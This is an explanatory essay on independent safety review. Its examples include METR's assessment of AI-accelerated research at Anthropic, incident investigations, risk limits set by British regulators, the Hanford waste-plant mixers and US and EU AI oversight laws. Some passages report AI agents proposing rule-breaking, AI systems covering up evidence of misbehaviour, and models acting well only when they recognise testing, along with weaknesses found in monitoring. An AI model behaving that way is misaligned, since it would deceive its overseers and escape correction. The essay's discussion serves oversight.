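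METR then found that Anthropic's index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For comparison, an index that used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30 has doubled its rate, as Thomas explains in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the company had made about as much progress on the tests in one year as in the previous two.

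Much of this was visible only from inside the company. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that Anthropic had made one big jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace.

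A one-time jump in AI ability and a lasting increase in its pace of improvement look alike at first, because both put the latest models above the old trend. One way to distinguish them is to fit several curves to the earlier data and see which best predicts data left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this method to four measures of general AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Because a new training method can bend the curve in the same way as AI assistance, the curve alone can't show which caused the acceleration.

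Comparing a company with its own past also relies on a single company's history. If Anthropic was unusually slow in its early years, a return to normal would look like acceleration. Suppose the index rose by 15 points a year before the change and 28.5 afterwards, a factor of 1.9. If a typical developer would have gained 19 points a year in the earlier period, the factor falls to 1.5 (these scores are also invented). Reviewers can't settle this from one company's records, so they should report the possibility and repeat the comparison with any outside data they can get.

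### Repeating the analysis with different choices

A confidence interval accounts for uncertainty from scatter in the scores, but normally not from the analyst's choice of dates, tests and models. Thomas reports that METR's estimate varied by more than its interval when METR changed those choices.

An invented example shows how easily this can happen. A developer's best model scored 100 in October 2023, 113 in October 2024, 121 in April 2025, 130 in October 2025, 143 in April 2026 and 158 in October 2026. Each rate in the table uses the first and last scores of the period.

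| Choice | Earlier rate, points a year | Later rate, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two years before October 2025 with the year after | 15 | 28 | 1.9 |
| Start the earlier period a year later, in October 2024 | 17 | 28 | 1.6 |
| Use only October 2023 to October 2024 as the earlier period | 13 | 28 | 2.2 |
| Put the change in April 2025 | 14 | 24.7 | 1.8 |
| Leave out the newest model | 15 | 26 | 1.7 |

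Every row is defensible, so someone who wanted a reassuring or alarming figure could pick one. Reviewers should publish the whole range and say which choice they would have made before seeing the results. Every choice here gives a ratio well above 1, so reviewers can be much more certain that there is an acceleration than of how large it is.

Reviewers also have to choose whether to study one developer or several. Revenue figures in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* show how combining companies can mislead. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10 times, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. Combining companies can also hide a real acceleration at one developer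 when the others are progressing steadily, so reviewers should calculate both the separate and the combined rates.

METR's final judgement was that progress had roughly doubled, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. This was rightly less precise than its calculation. Most of the project's staff shared the judgement, but METR acknowledges considerable disagreement within the team. METR was less sure how far the acceleration extended beyond well-specified tasks to broader work, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

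METR also listed reasons why its estimate of the acceleration might be too high or too low. It might be too high for the reasons in the first table. It might be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Such a list is more useful than a general warning about uncertainty because readers can watch for evidence on each point.

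### Dividing the credit

METR estimated that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, although Infobae reports that METR considered this figure very uncertain. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Progress can double mostly because of AI without AI alone having doubled it. If Anthropic's pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI, so AI multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. A reviewer whose criterion concerns the effect of AI alone needs to calculate this multiplier separately.

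METR's confidence about computing power is easier to defend than its 80% figure. The records should show whether the growth of computing power sped up, and if it didn't, it can't by itself have caused the change. There is no record of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so METR had to infer that from interviews, surveys and output, which vary a lot in quality.

### Grading the evidence

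Reviewers should grade each kind of evidence separately before combining it, or a large number from a poor source may dominate the result. The weights in this table are suggestions, except the one for the polls, which METR itself called very weak.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it could mislead | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, including those of unreleased models | How fast abilities are growing | Developers may train for the kinds of task in the tests | Strong on speed, weak on cause |
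| Records of computing power | Whether one rival explanation is true | The operator compiles them | Strong |
| Interviews | How people use AI in their work | Colleagues share beliefs, and the scope left out some topics | Moderate |
| Amount of code per person | Whether output has changed | More code isn't necessarily better code | Weak |
| The share of research that AI leads | How staff and AI divide the work | AI may help to make the ratings | Weak |
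| Informal polls | What staff believe about their own speed | People judge this badly | Very weak |

In these polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported an average twelvefold speedup. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had claimed with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Besides the low effort behind the answers, METR objected that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

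That difference can be large. Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time, and AI makes coding 12 times faster but doesn't speed up anything else. Work that took 100 hours now takes 60 + 40/12, or about 63 hours, so the researcher is only 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.7. The other 60% of the time might go to meetings, deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish.

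The wording of the question also matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a stricter test to an earlier claim that Anthropic's AI made its staff four times as productive, asking whether the company would be equally happy if every technical employee gave up AI but did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI helped that much.

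In *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median answer was that AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected this gap, since people can do low-value tasks faster without adding much value. It also had tentative reasons to think even the lower figures were too high.

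The best evidence that people misjudge their own speed is METR's 2025 experiment, in which programmers felt faster with AI but were slower. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains that sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from their normal work, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for, so the two sets of tasks should have been about equally hard. The tools have improved enormously since, so the slowdown itself is weak evidence about 2026, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. An AI developer could run a similar trial on a few teams, though staff would probably hate doing half their tasks without AI, and the trial would still measure only individuals.

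Code output can be measured without asking people for their opinions. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. But Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to convert the figure into a gain in each researcher's effective output. Every model gave a factor above two from AI coding tools alone. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when AI writes much of it. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

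Anthropic also rates how much of its research AI does, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that AI took part in more than 90% of the work by August but was not fully autonomous in any area. This fits what METR heard in interviews, that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. But reviewers can't tell from the 26% figure how much faster the work went. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate work that AI produced.

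Interviews, polls and surveys of the same staff shouldn't count as three independent confirmations. If everyone at a company believes that AI has transformed their work, all three will reflect that belief. METR's conclusion is more convincing because the test scores, which don't depend on what staff believe, also suggest a doubling. The scores support the estimate of overall speed more than the estimate of how much AI contributed to it.

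### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic received a report of about 100 pages and removed most of the key evidence, but it let METR publish its main conclusions about risk. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

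Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Outsiders couldn't try to interpret it themselves, so METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for such important questions.

The redactions make some findings harder to assess than others. For the measured acceleration, readers have the central estimate of 1.9, its interval and an account of the index. They know much less about METR's finding that nothing it saw was likely to stop further progress within 12 months because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was not confident in this finding, and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. The finding therefore deserves much less weight than the measured acceleration,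 although both are among METR's main results.

The same reviewer had faced a much smaller problem earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The report's subject may explain the difference, because a competitor can learn more from what speeds up research than from how an agent misbehaves.

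Sam McCandlish relied on the same point when he defended the redactions, saying that the details could help others go faster. In his statement, printed by ETV Bharat, he also called the details commercially sensitive and said that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently. He added that Anthropic was still considering whether it had redacted too much.

His argument is strong for the details of a training method but weaker for the size of an effect. A competitor can't copy an effect size, though knowing it might help them choose which line of research to pursue. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a financial interest in what investors and competitors could read. Anthropic both benefited from the redactions and decided how far they went, but none of this proves that they were excessive.

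A neutral reader could help here too. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. A legislature could have technical staff read the report in private and say whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusions. This would give the public a second opinion without revealing the details to competitors. It would be better to agree on the reader before the review starts, when neither side knows what the evidence will show.

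Anthropic's own analysis, which McCandlish promised on 5 November and said was due "in the coming weeks", can't replace an independent one. Readers could compare it with METR's to see whether the dates, models and tests differ, and whether it includes any evidence that Anthropic had removed from METR's.

### Six days to investigate an incident

METR had 11 weeks at Anthropic. Reviewers who have to explain an incident usually get much less time, because people want answers quickly. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 spent six days on site. METR called the investigation "brief" in the title of its report, published on 26 August.

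According to that report, OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total. Reading 70,000 items at 30 seconds each would take 583 hours, not counting interviews or time to think about what the messages meant. A team that small has to read a sample, or have AI agents read the records and pick out what matters.

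A quick investigation can still establish a lot. A message in which an agent proposes to break a rule is evidence, however little else the reviewers have read. But if they find no message of a particular kind, they may have missed it. They would also have to repeat the conditions to show how often agents would behave the same way again, and these investigators could not query the model involved. Reports on short investigations should therefore separate what the reviewers found from what they looked for and did not find.

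METR's *Updates* lists guidance, published on 28 July, on how outsiders could investigate such incidents. The guidance covers the questions they should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. A developer could agree to terms like these before anything goes wrong, so that investigators don't spend their first days negotiating.

### When AI reads the records

Reviewers will probably rely more on AI as the records grow. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions. Business Today reports that one automated monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 and another flagged one or two transcripts per 1,000. People reviewed only about 50 high-priority cases a week.

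An AI tool used to read messages can miss relevant ones without leaving any sign. Suppose 70 of 70,000 messages matter to an investigation, and the tool finds 60 of them but wrongly flags 700 irrelevant ones. The reviewers check all 760 by hand, find the 60 and believe their search was thorough. If they then read 300 of the remaining messages at random, they have only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the ten that the tool missed. Finding none in a sample of that size is therefore poor evidence that the tool found everything.

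Reviewers could test the AI model they use to search the records by writing 20 messages like those they are looking for and hiding them in a copy of the records. If the model finds 17, they can estimate that it catches about 85% of such messages. They can also run a second model from another developer, since two versions of the same model may well miss the same things. The operator won't want its records on a competitor's computers, so the reviewers could run a model with publicly available weights on the operator's own machines.

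Reviewers should be especially careful when the tool comes from the company under review, or when they read only what the operator's monitors have flagged, because they will miss whatever those monitors miss. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring, they found a number of new weaknesses in three weeks, according to METR. METR has also warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so the logs may be incomplete too. Before using any tool to read the records, reviewers should find out whether the agents could have edited or deleted them.

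AI can help with analysis as well as reading. Kwa disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics in his estimate of researchers' output but that no second person had. This was good practice, particularly because he was studying the company that makes Claude. Other reviewers should also say which steps AI did or checked, and they should have a person read the original passage behind every important finding.

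## Turning the findings into a decision

A decision-maker may read only the first page of a review, so the reviewers need to put their findings there in words that are hard to misread.

### Wording the findings

If the reviewers say they are unhappy with the propellant plant, they could mean any of three things, and each calls for a different response.

| Finding | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
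| The plant is unsafe | The reviewers calculate an explosion every 200 years, and the limit is one in 10,000 years | Refuse permission until the design changes |
| Nobody has shown that the plant is safe | The emergency valve might work, but nobody has tried it with hot propellant | Require the test before the plant opens |
| The operator's method is unsound | The operator assumed without evidence that two safeguards fail independently | Require a corrected assessment |

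A newspaper may report any of these as "experts say plant is unsafe", while the operator replies that the experts found no danger. Reviewers can prevent both misreadings by also stating what they did not find. For the untested valve, they could write, "We have found neither that the plant is safe nor that it is unsafe."

The decision-maker also needs to know how much is missing from the operator's case. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, puts the burden of proof on the operator, but the regulator may still grant permission if the gap is so small that refusal would be disproportionate. If reviewers write only "not demonstrated", the regulator has to guess how large the gap is, which could be anything from a missing signature to a missing safety system.

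Reviewers should give the risk and their confidence in it separately. "Low risk" could mean that they measured the risk and found it low, or that they know little and have seen nothing alarming. For the propellant plant, they might estimate one explosion in 500 to 50,000 years, and explain that the range is wide mainly because the valve is untested.

If a member disagrees, the report should include that person's reasons and, if possible, a numerical estimate. A compromise such as "moderate concern" could hide that the only combustion expert on the panel thinks the plant will explode within 20 years.

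The reviewers should also state what evidence would change their conclusion. They might promise to withdraw their objection if the valve empties the vessel within 40 seconds in each of 20 tests with hot propellant, and to call the plant unsafe if any test takes longer than 90 seconds. Twenty successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level, so the number of tests should depend on how reliable the valve has to be.

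### Who sets the limit, and what Britain chose

The people who set the limit on a risk should answer to those who bear it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published these guidelines for the yearly risk of death in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001):

| Yearly risk | HSE's position |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Unacceptable, except for fairly exceptional groups |
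| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable |
| Below 1 in a million for either | Broadly acceptable |
| Above 1 in 5,000 for an accident at one major site that kills 50 or more | Intolerable |

HSE based the last limit on the risk from industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Analysts had estimated that risk, but elected politicians decided whether residents should live with it. Parliament discussed the reports on the plants, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

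HSE regards a risk between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels as tolerable only if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. ONR stresses that a tolerable risk differs from an acceptable one. People put up with a tolerable risk because they want the benefit, and they expect the operator to keep looking for ways to reduce it. In 2025, HSE was reviewing its guidance for inspectors on this principle but did not intend to change the tolerability framework (HSE, 2025).

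British law requires an operator to adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure would remove. The courts have not settled what counts as grossly disproportionate. For high risks, ONR suggests as a starting point that operators should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million.

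Suppose a second emergency valve would remove 90% of the risk of an explosion that would kill 20 people, and the propellant plant will run for 30 years. The table applies the factor of ten throughout.

| Yearly chance of an explosion without the valve | Average number of deaths prevented | Most the operator would have to spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.54 | £5.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.054 | £540,000 |
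| 1 in 1 million | 0.00054 | £5,400 |

If the valve costs £200,000, the answer depends on a probability that nobody knows. HSE takes a precautionary approach when there is good reason to fear serious harm but no way to estimate its likelihood. It constructs credible scenarios and regulates on that basis. For example, it can assume that exposure to a suspected carcinogen will cause cancer. This lets a regulator act without a probability, but somebody still has to decide which scenarios are credible, and at an unprecedented plant the whole dispute may be about that decision.

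The limits work even less well when an accident could kill people everywhere, as Kent found when he scaled up a British radiation limit to judge colliders. If a facility had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone, the risk to each person would be at the edge of what HSE calls broadly acceptable, but the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year.

Extending the Canvey Island limit gives a very different answer. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years is an average of 0.01 a year. An accident that would kill eight billion people would have to be rarer than once in 800 billion years to stay within that average, and no safety argument could show that it is. HSE says that the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites.

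No parliament represents everyone a global accident could kill, and reviewers have no authority to accept the risk for them. Reviewers can, however, tell the decision-maker who would bear the risk without having agreed to it, and how likely an accident would have to be before the benefits no longer justified the risk.

### Approving a facility in stages

A decision-maker who can't get a trustworthy probability can approve the facility in stages. The operator can first run it without the hazardous material, then on a limited scale, and only then fully. Before each stage there should be a hold point, which the operator may not pass until someone else has checked that it has met stated conditions. ONR does this with new nuclear plants, giving permission at key stages after considering the safety case and inspecting the site's readiness.

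| Stage | Propellant plant | AI training run | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial without the hazard | Pump water and harmless liquids through the pipes | Try the monitoring and shutdown systems on an old, weak model | Leaks, dead alarms and confusing instructions | How the real propellant or new model behaves |
| Limited operation | Make 100 small batches with few people on site | Pause training at set points to test saved copies | Common failures | Rare failures, and those that appear only at full scale |
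| Full operation | Make normal batches and report near misses | Finish the run and let staff use the model widely | Wear, complacency and some rarer failures | Failures too rare to have happened yet |

The conditions should be specific and written down before the stage begins, for example "100 consecutive batches below 90°C" rather than "satisfactory performance", which people could dispute. Even 100 good batches are consistent with up to 3% of batches overheating, so limited operation is better for testing the assumptions behind a safety argument, such as how fast the vessel loses heat, than for proving that an explosion is rare.

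A hold point also needs someone who can say no. Saying no gets harder as the project goes on, because the operator has spent more money and hired more people. The most important hold point is often the one before construction, when changing the design is still cheap.

Staging works when the early failures are small enough to learn from. If the first serious failure could be irreversible, such as a virus spreading across a country or an AI model copying itself onto computers around the world, a shorter trial makes disaster less likely but doesn't reduce the harm it would do. Before starting the first stage at which this could happen, the operator has to justify it using theory, partial precedents and tested containment. If the justification is too weak, the only option left is not to start that stage. HSE's policy is to consider a ban when no control measure can be trusted to work.

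An AI model can become dangerous partway through a stage of training, and it may behave well in a trial because it recognises that it is being tested. If OpenAI carries out its proposal to use safety cases for training, each recheck of the safety case could serve as a hold point, provided that someone outside the team running the training can refuse to let it continue.

### The mixers at Hanford

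The waste treatment plant at Hanford had no effective hold point before construction. Plutonium production had left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, many of which are leaking, according to Weapons Complex Monitor. In 2000 the US Department of Energy (DOE) hired the engineering company Bechtel to design and build a plant that would turn the waste into glass. To save time, Bechtel started building long before it finished the design.

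A pretreatment building was supposed to separate the waste into a small, highly radioactive part and a much larger, less radioactive part. Some of its tanks would stand in sealed concrete rooms that nobody could enter during the plant's planned 40 years of operation. Ordinary stirrers wear out, so the designers chose pulse jet mixers, which have no moving parts inside the tank. Each one is a tube with its open end near the bottom of the tank. A vacuum draws waste up into the tube, then compressed air drives it out, and the jet stirs up whatever has settled. British nuclear plants had used similar devices, but nobody had shown that they could handle such thick and varied waste in such large tanks.

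If the jets were too weak, plutonium particles could collect at the bottom and start a nuclear chain reaction. Hydrogen, which radiation produces in the waste, could build up in the sediment, escape all at once and explode. The sediment could also interfere with the instruments that controlled the jets.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. The board can't close a plant or order the department to do anything. But it has to publish its recommendations, and the Secretary of Energy has to answer them publicly.

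On 17 December 2010, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2010) unanimously approved a recommendation calling for large-scale testing of the mixers. It judged that the tests so far were not enough to show that the system would work at full scale. The board found that DOE had not shown the design to be safe, and it did not need to prove that an accident would happen.

DOE sent what it described as an acceptance in February 2011. In May, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2011) questioned whether the wording amounted to one. The energy secretary, Chu (2011), gave a definite acceptance in June in *DOE Final Decision to Accept Recommendation 2010-2*. The Department of Energy (2011) sent its plan for carrying out the recommendation in November, nearly eleven months after the board made it. The duty to reply gave the board a way to challenge an ambiguous answer, but it didn't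 make DOE respond quickly.

The board had also investigated how the project treated people who raised concerns. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager at a subcontractor, lost his post on the project in July 2010 after he raised technical problems, including some about mixing. The board's second recommendation, *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, June 2011), concluded that managers' behaviour discouraged staff from reporting safety problems. Reviewers elsewhere should include such behaviour in their findings, because it makes all the operator's other evidence less reliable.

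In 2012 DOE stopped most construction on the pretreatment building while it worked on mixing and other technical problems. By January 2014 it had developed "an entirely new approach" to mixing, so the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2014) closed its recommendation. The board still warned of unresolved safety issues (Schneider and Nartker, 2014, *DNFSB Closes Out Recommendation on Hanford Vit Plant Mixing Issue*). DOE also decided to send the less radioactive waste directly to its own glass-making plant, so that the plant could start without the pretreatment building.

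That plant began treating radioactive waste in October 2025. The Department of Energy's *Over 100,000 Gallons of Hanford Tank Waste Turned to Glass* describes this as commissioning, which would continue for another year while staff built up to steady production. The plant had treated 52,251 gallons by 11 March 2026 (Beaver, 2026, *Vit plant continues hot commissioning*) and more than 100,000 by the end of May. The second 50,000 gallons took about half as long as the first, but the total was still less than 0.2% of the waste.

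The plant for the most radioactive waste is unfinished. Its contractor's website, Hanford Vit Plant, says Bechtel was bringing the design to 90% completion and had finished two of six tests of the melter and exhaust systems. A court-approved agreement requires treatment there to begin by 2033, according to ENR's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup*.

### Did the board prevent harm or delay the clean-up?

The argument that the board prevented harm depends on the mixers being in sealed rooms. Workers could not have gone in to repair them if they had failed after the plant opened, so the tests had to come first. DOE also abandoned the approach the board criticised, which suggests that the criticism was sound. However, nobody can show that the original mixers would have caused an accident.

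The case against the board is that the old tanks kept leaking while DOE redesigned the plant. The American Nuclear Society's *Vit Plant delayed* says that the plant should have started in 2007 and that a court has granted five delays. The leaks were already happening, whereas a mixing accident was only a possibility. ONR's approach would help here because, after judging the plant itself, ONR considers whether delay would increase the risk elsewhere. It recognises that a modest improvement now can be safer overall than a larger one years later.

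The timing suggests that the board caused only part of the delay and added cost. Before the board made its recommendation on mixing, DOE's cost estimate had already risen from about $4.3 billion in 2000 to more than $12 billion in 2006, and the planned completion date had slipped from 2011 to 2019. Some of that increase came from a stricter earthquake standard, which the board had also prompted. The estimate reached about $17 billion in 2016, but the mixers explain only part of the later growth because the project had other technical and management problems.

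Constructing the pretreatment building before testing the mixers at full scale was probably the more expensive mistake. A hold point requiring those tests first would have delayed the start of work, but it would have exposed the problem before workers poured the concrete. DOE could also have arranged much earlier to treat the less radioactive waste without first solving the mixing problem.

The plan to turn the less radioactive waste into glass may have been a larger mistake, and no review of the mixers could have corrected it. The American Nuclear Society argues that grout, a cement mixture, suits this waste better. But the society's *GAO* explains that DOE's policy of managing all the tank waste as high-level waste limits the alternatives. Reviewers who think they are examining the wrong design should say so, even if nobody asked them to compare it with another.

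### What an AI review can set in motion

Hanford's board could at least force a public answer. The table compares the possible results of reviewing a frontier AI developer under the main American and European arrangements as of December 2026. A dash means a brief search found no published detail.

| Arrangement | Who must act | By when | Possible consequence | Can anyone stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
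| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027; yearly audits from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | Civil penalties | Published legal summaries mention no such power |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, which must set criteria for verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | A court may consider an audit as evidence | Not under this law |
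| California AB 1405 | The state, which must create a register of AI auditors | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | Fines, compulsory safeguards or withdrawal from the EU market | No express power |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | – | Public criticism | Only the companies themselves |

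Of the three US states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for a safety framework, so the audit does not review whether training is safe.

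Only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. Incident reports may prompt faster action than audits do. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

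Developers in California don't have to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer that hires one may pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule alone would not have fixed the audits in Gujarat, because plants could still have chosen lenient auditors. AB 1405 adds standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

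Under an early version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence. This seems wise while auditors have no settled way to measure the risk, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer for one.

The EU AI Act gives a regulator the strongest powers in the table. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Under Articles 92 and 93, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can also demand safeguards and restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Article 90 lets a scientific panel alert the Commission to a danger, and The Next Web's *California is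 deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. But Article 2 exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission's power over a model still in training is doubtful.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. ITPro reports that OpenAI says its new outside assessments support its commitments under the accord. The accord gives nobody the legal power to make OpenAI act if an assessor finds a serious problem.

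A court might go further than any of these arrangements. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Until a court ruling or a new law changes this, it is mainly the developer who decides whether to stop a training run on a reviewer's advice.

Legislators who don't want to give reviewers a veto could instead require developers to answer their recommendations, as DOE had to at Hanford. A developer would have to accept or reject each recommendation in public, give its reasons, and set a date for any change it accepts. The deadlines would have to be much shorter than at Hanford, because an AI developer could train and release several new models in the eleven months DOE took to produce a plan.
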